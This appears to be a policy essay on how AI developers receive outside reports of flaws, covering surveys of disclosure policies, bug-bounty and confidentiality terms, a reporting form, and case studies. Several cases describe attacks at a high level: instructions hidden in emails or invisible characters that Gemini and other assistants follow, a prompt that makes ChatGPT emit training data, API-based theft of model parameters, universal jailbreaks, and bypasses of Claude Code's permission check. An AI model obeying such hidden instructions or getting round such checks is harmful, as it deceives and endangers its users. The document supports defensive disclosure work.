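Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm with a commercial reason to keep its lists complete. For each company, they searched the major platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope), a directory of the files where websites name their security contacts, and the wider web, then checked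 the company's own site.

The survey found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 companies (36 per cent). About 40 per cent of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent published rules for reports but paid nothing, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. Companies that make their own models did best, with 48 per cent mentioning AI flaws and only 8 per cent lacking a channel. Among vendors of data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel, although these products may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

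Piao and colleagues divided the AI-related text of the 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then labelled the rest. The labels are probably reliable, so more of the uncertainty comes from how few policies mention any given flaw.

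The table shows how often policies that mention a flaw accept reports of it. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 companies, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3.4% |
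| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1.1% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% | 0.4% |

The study's introduction gives 17 per cent for hallucination, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14 per cent. More importantly, the percentages cover only the companies that mention each issue, not the whole industry. The 71 per cent for prompt injection represents at most ten of the 264 companies explicitly accepting it, and only three accept jailbreaks. If two of the companies that exclude jailbreaks started accepting them, the share would rise from 27 to 45 per cent.

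Companies are most willing to accept a flaw when the policy defines it by what an attacker achieves, such as reading another customer's data. Policies accepted 91 per cent of the flaws they defined this way. This helps explain why they accept prompt injection, which usually harms an innocent customer, more often than jailbreaks.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The most common reason companies gave for excluding an AI flaw, cited by eight, was that it had no demonstrable impact on security. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five said such flaws cannot be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

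Google's policy excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a sensible reason to keep them out of a programme about stolen data, but it doesn't justify having no programme for them, because someone who gets instructions for a weapon in their own session can harm people outside it.

Google also warns that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". The same is true of prompt injection, which Google's bounty covers, according to Longpre and colleagues. They found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Infeasibility therefore can't explain why Google excludes the fourth category.

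OpenAI made a similar argument in the policy that Piao and colleagues studied. It considered bug bounties unsuitable for model safety issues because such issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That description is close to the definition of a design flaw, so a bounty that applied this reasoning strictly would pay for bugs that a developer can fix alone and reject the flaws that most need coordinated repair.

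Piao and colleagues offer a better defence of the exclusions. Nobody expects a spell-checker to stop working when someone writes an abusive letter, so preventing harmful content is arguably a new expectation of software and not part of security. This argument is persuasive for rude language but less so for help with biological weapons, because developers have built classifiers specifically to block such help. Bypassing those classifiers defeats a control that the developers themselves consider necessary.

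### Companies that say nothing

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report at least some AI flaws. Of these, nine actively encourage such reports, often with examples or a separate reward scale, 29 only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight offer an unpaid side channel, such as a separate email address. The largest group, of 115 companies, has a reporting channel but does not mention AI flaws. The remaining 103 are "restrictive".

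This last label is slightly misleading. Only seven of the 103 companies explicitly reject reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel and may just be young and disorganised. The group sizes also put the number of companies that mention AI flaws at 53 (the 46 proactive ones and the seven that reject reports), not 48, so the boundaries between groups are approximate.

Google and Meta are among the nine most encouraging, or "proactive", companies, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

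Companies may also act on AI flaws that their policies do not mention. The code editor Cursor had no policy on AI flaws, yet it patched one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's computer. Another 49 companies with no stated policy on AI flaws receive reports through platforms whose forms list them, so a finder can submit one without knowing whether the company will accept it. Ten companies run private bounties whose scope only invited researchers can see. The share of companies that would act on a report of prompt injection is therefore almost certainly higher than 3.8 per cent, but policy texts cannot show how much higher.

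A company that builds on someone else's model may want to help but be unable to. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so that the finder knows where to report.

### Policies compared with incidents and research

To gauge roughly whether policies cover the problems that occur, Piao and colleagues examined 320 pre-2025 incidents involving companies in the sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents, and misinformation 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the companies accept reports about such content. Both the policies and papers at four security conferences mostly concerned technical attacks.

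The mismatch is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Journalists can easily notice a chatbot that insults people, but they may miss a flaw that exposed data if the company repairs it quietly. A count of incidents also gives an insulting reply the same weight as a serious breach. Even if misinformation is the more common problem, paying for a report of each false statement a chatbot makes would be an odd way to reduce it.

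Policies also came later than the research. In 2006 academics were asking whether machine learning could be secure, and in 2016 they published the first attack that extracted a model. Google and Microsoft were the first to explicitly accept reports of model extraction, in 2023. The earliest policy change that Piao and colleagues found came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. They date the first acceptance of prompt injection, by the software company Asana, to 2020, which is surprisingly early for a problem that became widely known only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

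Policies then changed quickly. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70 per cent of the mentions of AI in policies, compared with about 45 per cent of the incidents and of the papers. Before 2023, companies could have accepted reports of AI flaws under their general terms, so the delay does not prove neglect. The comparison with research is also imprecise, because the study reports 260 papers in one place and 359 in another.

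### Twelve reporting forms

A finder whose flaw is in scope still has to fill in a form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three run by security organisations, and several public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers who receive reports and security researchers who write them. These researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form on real flaws they had already found.

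The comparison and the interviews revealed five problems. The reporting channels are hard to find, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any. The channels differ in which flaws they accept and in the categories they use, so a report written for one does not fit another. Most forms also do not collect details that developers need to repair a flaw.

The fourth problem is that recipients rarely share reports. Eight of the 12 systems have some procedure for doing so, but developers seldom seem to use one to warn competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this essential for deciding how urgent the flaw is.

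The last problem is that some material is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a finder who saves the image as evidence may commit a crime, and so may anyone who receives it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 forms gave guidance on this.

### Short forms and useful reports

Security researchers, who write reports, warned that long forms would discourage reporting. Developers, who receive them, wanted more detail, including links to the session in which the flaw appeared and the reporter's country, because legal duties vary by country. Existing forms vary widely in length and detail.

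| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (security bounty) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit organisation, collects reports of attacks on AI systems. OpenAI's short form can cover a lot because it uses open text boxes, but someone at the company then has to extract the details by hand. FLARE-AI ranks best in this comparison partly because its designers chose which kinds of information the comparison counts.

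FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by including only relevant questions. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has happened, whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. For example, someone reporting a chatbot's accidental bad advice does not have to describe an attacker's methods.

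Most of the later questions are optional, and the form offers "unknown" as an answer where a finder may not know. This lowers the burden but doesn't remove the conflict. If finders skip the optional questions, the developer will still have to write back, which it can't do when the report is anonymous.

Security researchers also worried that near-identical reports would flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar ones. This would save time, but developers should still keep the similar reports, because variants that continue to arrive after a patch point to a design flaw.

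### One report, several recipients

When the form is complete, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the finder has named the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers as recipients, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. It sends the report to the recipients the finder chooses, either by email or directly into their systems. It can also convert the report to a recipient's own categories. Finders who want to handle everything themselves can download the file without sending it.

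Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models can now send the same report to all three, and to CERT/CC if the companies need to agree on a publication date.

FLARE-AI limits the added risk of leaks by not storing reports by default. It is designed to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. But it cannot make recipients keep a report confidential, reply or repair anything.

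Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Their user tests improved the wording and layout, which is useful but much easier than changing what companies do. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe. Several recipients have promised to connect their systems, so it should soon be possible to compare their response times before and after they connect.

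### The terms of the main programmes

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic now have several programmes between them, with very different terms.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for flaws that do not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts prompt injections that make a victim's AI agent leak data or do something harmful, if they work at least 50 per cent of the time. It also covers certain other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. Piao and colleagues' survey is out of date on this point, since it classed OpenAI among the companies with only an unpaid side channel.

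The 50 per cent threshold makes reports easy to verify, but it excludes serious flaws. An injection that works one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker can easily send ten emails. A lower threshold, with a requirement to report the number of attempts, would cover such cases but would require more testing.

OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks. The company may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is a serious obstacle for design flaws, because finders are least likely to know a discrete remedy for these flaws.

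OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks privately through a bounty programme that began with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) then offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

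Anthropic runs a similar closed programme. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its classifiers. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric, so participants cannot check the award for a jailbreak in advance or easily dispute it.

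Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 after its suspension, then opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this programme pays nothing but lets anyone submit without a non-disclosure agreement.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Highest reward for a jailbreak | Publication by the finder | Telling other affected developers |
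|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Case by case | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Barred by non-disclosure agreement | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, closed | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after repair | Not clearly allowed |
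| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber, Claude Fable 5 | None | After agreeing on the timing | Explicitly allowed |
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | By email only, outside the bounty | None stated | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws |

The last row comes from the terms that Anthropic published on the bounty platform HackerOne in May 2026. Under these terms, Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This avoids paying repeatedly for trivial variations, but gives finders little reason to show that a flaw recurs.

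The same document describes a recurring flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers had found ways around this check. Anthropic says it is working on a "more holistic fix" and will probably close further reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. Repairing the whole class is the right response, but someone should check the later reports against the new design before closing them, because some may describe cases it misses.

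Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on in-product reporting buttons, which let users flag a response but not describe the method behind it. xAI's bounty refers problems with its models to a safety email address. None of these arrangements offers a reward, and the buttons are unsuitable for reporting a universal jailbreak because the method matters much more than any one response.

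### Whether testers are safe from legal action

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18 per cent of the others. Mentioning AI flaws and offering a safe harbor probably both reflect a more developed security programme.

A safe harbor may still leave out jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, as judged by Anthropic alone. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, yet in it Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks to the company. People who report a jailbreak this way cannot be sure that the promise covers the testing they did to find it. Participants in the closed programme are better off,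 because Anthropic explicitly authorises their red-teaming. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties do not mention a safe harbor.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge ordinary vulnerability reports within three business days. But none of these programme pages lists how many reports the developer received, what share it accepted or how long repairs took. A developer with excellent terms could still ignore most reports, and one with no programme could respond quickly to a researcher it knows.

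### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

Participants in Anthropic's closed programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks it has already repaired. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

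The main reason for such agreements is that publishing a jailbreak before the flaw is fixed would help attackers, and critics accept this. There is also a case for keeping the jailbreak secret afterward, because the first fix for a design flaw is often only partial. Anthropic also keeps its test questions and classifier details confidential, which makes sense because both could help someone prepare an attack.

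Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that the secrecy has no end date. Embargoes in software security traditionally lasted a few months, and finders could still privately tell other affected parties. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation, possibly without pay, what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that permanent secrecy protects developers' reputations, because the public cannot learn how often outsiders defeat a safeguard or how long the repair takes.

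Anthropic follows different rules when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets timelines for publication, including 90 days for flaws that Anthropic reports before 2027. The same deadline would be hard to apply to every jailbreak, since some have no complete repair, but it would be practical to hold a review after 90 days at which Anthropic had to justify further secrecy.

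The restriction on telling other developers is the hardest to defend. If a participant finds that a jailbreak also works on Google's models, the agreement does not clearly allow them to warn Google, though Google could keep the method just as confidential. The restriction also conflicts with two other Anthropic documents. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report a shared vulnerability to every affected organisation, and *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other. The developers can exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they do not publish how much they exchange.

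The agreements may also discourage good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on the forum Hacker News, where one user interested in OpenAI's biology bounty called the agreement "a lot to ask". A few comments are not enough to tell how many capable researchers stay away because of the terms. The rewards, however, encourage testers. The person who spent 100 hours on one of the earlier universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers would earn $350 an hour at today's top rate, although most participants never find a universal jailbreak.

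Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers. The agreement would preserve most of the protection against attackers.

Anthropic already accepts similar terms for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it does so because the US government pressured it over Claude Fable 5, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. Pressure may well have mattered, but cyber and biological harms also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a software vulnerability, the vendor can often patch it, while there may be no comparable defence against a new pathogen. That could justify keeping biological jailbreaks secret for longer, but it doesn't justify withholding them from another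 developer whose model gives the same answers.

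## Case reports: what happened after a flaw was reported

The only way to learn whether developers keep the promises in their reporting policies is to follow individual reports from the first email to publication. The best precedent for a design flaw shared by competitors comes from processors, where the repair was slow, partial and expensive.

### Spectre and Meltdown

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. An attacker can detect these traces by timing later operations, and use them to work out data that should have been out of reach. The Meltdown attack used this to let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. The Spectre attack made other programs leak their own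 data, on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

The processors were working as designed. Guessing ahead was one of the main reasons they were fast, so the companies couldn't simply remove it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told the three companies on 1 June 2017. It normally publishes after 90 days, but the parties agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Meanwhile, two more teams independently discovered Meltdown, and another group also discovered Spectre. Ozment's explanation for rediscovery fits this case, since published work on related weaknesses had drawn several groups to the same part of the processor.

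Large operating-system makers and cloud companies had months to prepare under the embargo, but the FreeBSD project heard only in late December, and OpenBSD and many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel later told members of the US Congress that it had not warned the government's computer emergency team in advance because it knew of no exploitation. CERT/CC got no advance warning either. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel had told some large customers in China before the flaws became public, which raised the concern that the Chinese government might have known before the US government.

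Work on the repair revealed the flaw before the companies had planned to announce it. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through an unusually large change to how the system protects its memory. In late December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's processors did not need the change, which narrowed down the cause. The Register reported on a serious Intel flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after the first report.

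CERT/CC's first public advice was to replace the processor. This was correct as a full remedy but useless to most people, and CERT/CC soon changed its advice to installing updates. In Intel's own tests in January 2018, the updates slowed recent home computers by roughly 6 per cent or less on a common office benchmark, and slowed some storage-heavy server tasks by 18 to 25 per cent. Some of the first updates also made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing them.

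New variants of Spectre kept appearing for years. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, an attack that defeated a widely used Spectre defence on some processors. They found that the patches for it slowed those processors by a further 14 to 39 per cent.

The seven-month embargo gave at least those included in it time to make a first repair, but the flaw remained. No realistic embargo could have lasted until people had replaced their processors. AI developers face a similar choice between accepting some remaining risk and making the product worse for everyone.

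### Text that people cannot see

Boucher, Shumailov, Anderson and Papernot described a flaw in language systems in *Bad Characters* (2021). Text can contain characters that are invisible on the screen or look identical to others, so a translation system or a filter for abusive language may receive something quite different from what a person sees. Adding or substituting a few of these characters was enough to break most of the systems the researchers tested, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft.

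Two of them, Boucher and Anderson, found that related tricks could hide malicious changes in a program's source code from human reviewers, a flaw they called Trojan Source. In July 2021 they began telling 19 software suppliers about it and offered a 99-day embargo. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch before the flaw became public on 1 November. Other replies ranged from bounty offers to quick dismissals. So about half of the suppliers agreed to repair the shared flaw, although the report was clear and well documented and software companies could understand the problem without any knowledge of AI.

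Developers of the language systems also had a partial remedy. They could remove or flag suspicious characters before the text reached the model, but only some did. In September 2025, more than four years after *Bad Characters*, the security company FireTail reported to Google that its Gemini assistant would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Google replied that this was not a security bug, because it could only help someone who was already deceiving the user. FireTail found the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot appeared to clean the text first. The 2025 problem differs somewhat from the original one, since it plants an instruction rather than just confusing the system, but the comparison between assistants shows that a basic repair was available to companies that wanted it.

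### Training data from ChatGPT

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to act as a conversational assistant, and in ordinary testing it rarely repeated text from its training data. On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that a simple kind of request made it do so about 150 times as often. They spent about $200 on queries for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with real people's contact details.

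"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output its training data. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Within days, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a possible violation of its terms.

Nasr and colleagues had expected a repair of this kind. They distinguished the exploit, which a filter can block, from the vulnerability, which is the model's memorisation of part of its training data. Blocking the request leaves the memorised text in the model. In January 2024, researchers at Dropbox found that close variants of the blocked requests still worked, and OpenAI updated its filter again after they reported this.

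The security company Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an AI flaw to be fixed with a filter, stronger instructions or a change in what the model can retrieve, without changing the model itself. Mindgard judges the fix by its robustness and may keep the case open if someone can easily get around it by varying the prompt. By this standard the first filter would probably have failed. The policy also allows extra time for retraining if the developer protects users in the meantime, for example with a filter. This is a sensible way to handle a two-stage repair because it gives the developer credit for the quick fix without treating the repair as finished.

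The 90-day deadline in the ChatGPT case partly worked, because it gave OpenAI reasonable time and the public then learned of a privacy risk that ordinary tests had missed. But 90 days was far too short to build a new model that had memorised less. Publishing on day 90 was defensible mainly because the leaked text was limited and the method was so simple that others were likely to find it. The same deadline would be much harder to defend for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

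### Part of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover one layer of a commercial model's parameters through its ordinary programming interface. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, and they estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interface was meant to sell the model's answers while keeping its parameters secret, but it gave customers enough numerical detail about those answers to work out the layer.

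Before publication, Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the flaw, along with several others whose services might have been vulnerable to a variant of the attack. OpenAI gave permission for the test on its models and confirmed the results, and the team then deleted the parameters it had recovered. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the paper came out on 11 March, which restricted features that some honest customers used.

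Three days later, Finlayson and colleagues published a closely related, independently developed method. If OpenAI had persuaded the first team to wait another six months, the extra secrecy would have lasted less than a week. One coincidence doesn't establish how often such results are rediscovered, but it is a reason not to assume that only one team will find them.

This is probably the smoothest of the published AI cases. The finders were well known and some worked at Google, the flaw exposed the companies' own property, and a change to the interface could block the reported attack without retraining. Typical jailbreak reports lack the last two advantages, and often the first.

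### "Intended behaviour"

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer tested Gemini in Google Workspace, where it summarises emails and documents. HiddenLayer found that hidden instructions in an email could make Gemini show the recipient a false warning that their password had been stolen. It reported this and similar results to Google, which closed the reports as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". HiddenLayer published its findings in September 2024.

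Google's position is understandable despite the label. A summary is supposed to reflect the email, so a faithful summary of an email with a false warning may repeat that warning. The recipient still has to believe the warning and follow it to a malicious site, and Google has other defences against such sites. A company that accepted every report of a misleading summary as a vulnerability would soon have more reports than it could handle and no complete fix for any of them.

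I think HiddenLayer has the better argument. The recipient cannot see the instructions in the email and sees the warning in Google's own panel, so they have good reason to think the warning comes from Google. A visible phishing email cannot borrow Google's credibility so easily. No designer intends an assistant to take orders from a stranger's email, but this harmful behaviour follows from the deliberate choice to have the assistant read the whole message. That makes it a design flaw, although Google described it as intended.

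In July 2025, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0din, published a very similar attack on Gemini's email summaries. This time Google said it was strengthening its defences, had begun to introduce some of them, and had seen no evidence of anyone using the method against its customers. If that is right, the months of delay may have done little harm, though they left people to rediscover and report a weakness that Google already knew about.

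A developer can also warn users in advance to expect harmful behaviour. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a jailbreak that Mindgard found in xAI's model. Grok's terms of service warn that suggestive requests may lead to "dialogue" with sexual situations or violence. This warning partly excuses crude conversation, but does much less to excuse images. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the same technique could produce deepfakes of real people, who have never agreed to xAI's terms of service.

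The jailbreak still worked on the weekend before Axios published on 14 July. Mindgard's policy is to report flaws privately and publish after 30 days. If it did so here, xAI had about a month to repair the flaw and had not finished. But Mindgard also mentions a 90-day deadline in the policy and can change the timing at its discretion, so a vendor cannot be sure how long it has.

### Testers whom the developer invited

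Government institutes often test models under agreements with the developers, and their reports have had quicker results. In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of misleading the agent could take control of its session about half the time and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

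UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, tightening enforcement and training its classifiers further. Anthropic also gave both institutes access to its systems. It reported that one universal jailbreak they found led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching the jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

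Unlike outside finders, the institutes could try prototypes of a safeguard, see some of its internal workings and discuss results with the engineers who maintained it. An engineer who already knows the tester can also decide more quickly whether a report is serious. But the evidence of success comes mostly from the developers, who chose which examples to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a later universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a good working relationship did not end the problem.

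Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, falls between a government institute and a stranger in its relationship with developers. It tests models for several of them before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update the safeguard, and do not guarantee that they will act. The two have often had to contact someone they knew on the right team to get attention for a finding.

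### A universal jailbreak and an automated reply

By contrast, when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety email address in October 2025, he received only an automated reply, according to the essay he published with Gleave on 3 August 2026. His report included screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon.

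xAI's side of this story is missing. The company may have read the report and repaired the flaw without writing back, and Barton-Cooper doesn't say whether the jailbreak still works. Nobody has confirmed independently that the chemical guidance was correct, either. Yet the complaint holds up even if xAI did act. A finder who hears nothing for nine months cannot tell whether it is safe to publish, whether to warn other developers, or whether the email went to an address that nobody reads.

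FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that xAI had made thorough repairs. Those attacks may be unrelated to the one Barton-Cooper reported, but a company that had treated one universal jailbreak as evidence of a wider problem would probably have had fewer left.

A company might ignore such a report simply because its safety team is small or badly organised. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it might also avoid replying because a written acknowledgement could later help someone who sues the company to show that it knew of the danger. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability can discourage developers from documenting risks. This incentive is plausible, but there is no evidence that it influenced xAI. Ignoring an email would not necessarily protect the company anyway, because the finder still has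 proof of sending it.

### Hacktron's report to OpenAI

Hacktron, a security start-up, had a very different experience when it reported ordinary security bugs. On 25 July 2026 its researchers got into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees and from there reached a private code repository. They started with a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, made by another company, Discourse. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them get beyond the forum. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they reached the internal systems less than 72 hours after they first looked.

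They proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code, then stopped and told both companies. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the report, according to Hacktron. Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI* adds that OpenAI did this by limiting what the forum could access and cancelling all existing login tokens, and that Discourse released its own fix after two days. OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September, and Hacktron publicly disclosed the break-in on 18 September, 55 days after it happened.

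This case had almost none of the difficulties that make AI flaws hard to report. Hacktron was working within OpenAI's bug bounty, so it knew that it had permission to test and where to send the report. OpenAI could reproduce the result. Each company could repair its own part without waiting for the other, and doing so closed the reported route. The proposed code change also ruled out any dispute about severity.

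OpenAI told The Hacker News that the bounty recognised the finding on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse". A company can authorise tests of its own systems but not of somebody else's, so researchers who follow a chain of flaws from one company to another may lose their protection once they reach the second company's systems. The same would apply to someone who traces a prompt injection from one company's product to another company's underlying model.

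The case also bears on how long an embargo can last. Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to write the exploit for the forum. The older Opus 4.8 had found the flaw but could not produce a working exploit, while Opus 5 could. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, the researchers had an authorised version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help. Still, a new model release allowed a small team to exploit in days a flaw that had been hard to exploit. A vendor that postpones a repair because a flaw is "only theoretical" is assuming that no model released before the repair will be able to exploit it.

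Reporting an ordinary bug does not guarantee a quick answer. In 2025, Hacker News user requilence wrote that they had told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed other people's chat responses and had received only an automated reply, on 29 May. The user had avoided the bug bounty because its confidentiality terms would have prevented publication even after a fix, and planned to publish after 45 days. This is one person's account, but it resembles Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI more than Hacktron's with the same company.

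### The timelines compared

The table gives the cases for which at least the reply or the repair has a rough date.

| Case | Reported | Reply or repair | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | Partial fixes around publication; new variants for years | 3 January 2018 |
| Trojan Source | From July 2021 | 9 of 19 suppliers committed to a patch | 1 November 2021 |
| Training data from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | Filter by early December; variants worked in January 2024 | 28 November 2023 |
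| Part of a production model | Before publication | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication | 11 March 2024 |
| Gemini in Workspace | 2024 | "Intended behaviour"; some defences by July 2025 | September 2024 |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | 2025 | Fixed within one business day | September 2025 |
| Universal jailbreak of xAI's model | October 2025 | Automated reply only, by the finder's account | August 2026 |
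| Hacktron and OpenAI | About 25 July 2026 | OpenAI: about 14 hours; Discourse: two days | 18 September 2026 |

In each quick repair, the finder had a direct route to people who could fix the problem, and those people could stop the reported attack without changing the model. Hacktron reported through a bounty, CAISI reported through an existing agreement, and Carlini's team worked with OpenAI before publishing. The two finders who received automated replies had reported their flaws outside any such arrangement.

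Who would have been harmed also seems to matter. Hacktron had reached OpenAI's code, and the 2024 extraction exposed the companies' parameters, so the developers had good reason to hurry. The chemical jailbreak endangered people who had no connection with xAI. The ChatGPT Agent flaws are an exception, since they mainly threatened users, but a government institute reported them. There are too few cases to separate the effect of who was at risk from that of the finder's standing or the difficulty of the repair. Severity alone does not determine the response, since guidance on chemical weapons is at least as serious as access to a code repository, and the report about it got a far worse reply.

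A publication date helped make the ChatGPT flaw public, but it didn't produce a lasting repair. Deadlines work best when a vendor could fix the flaw but would otherwise delay. When a full fix requires a new model or processor, a deadline can at most speed up the first, partial fix.

### Which cases become public

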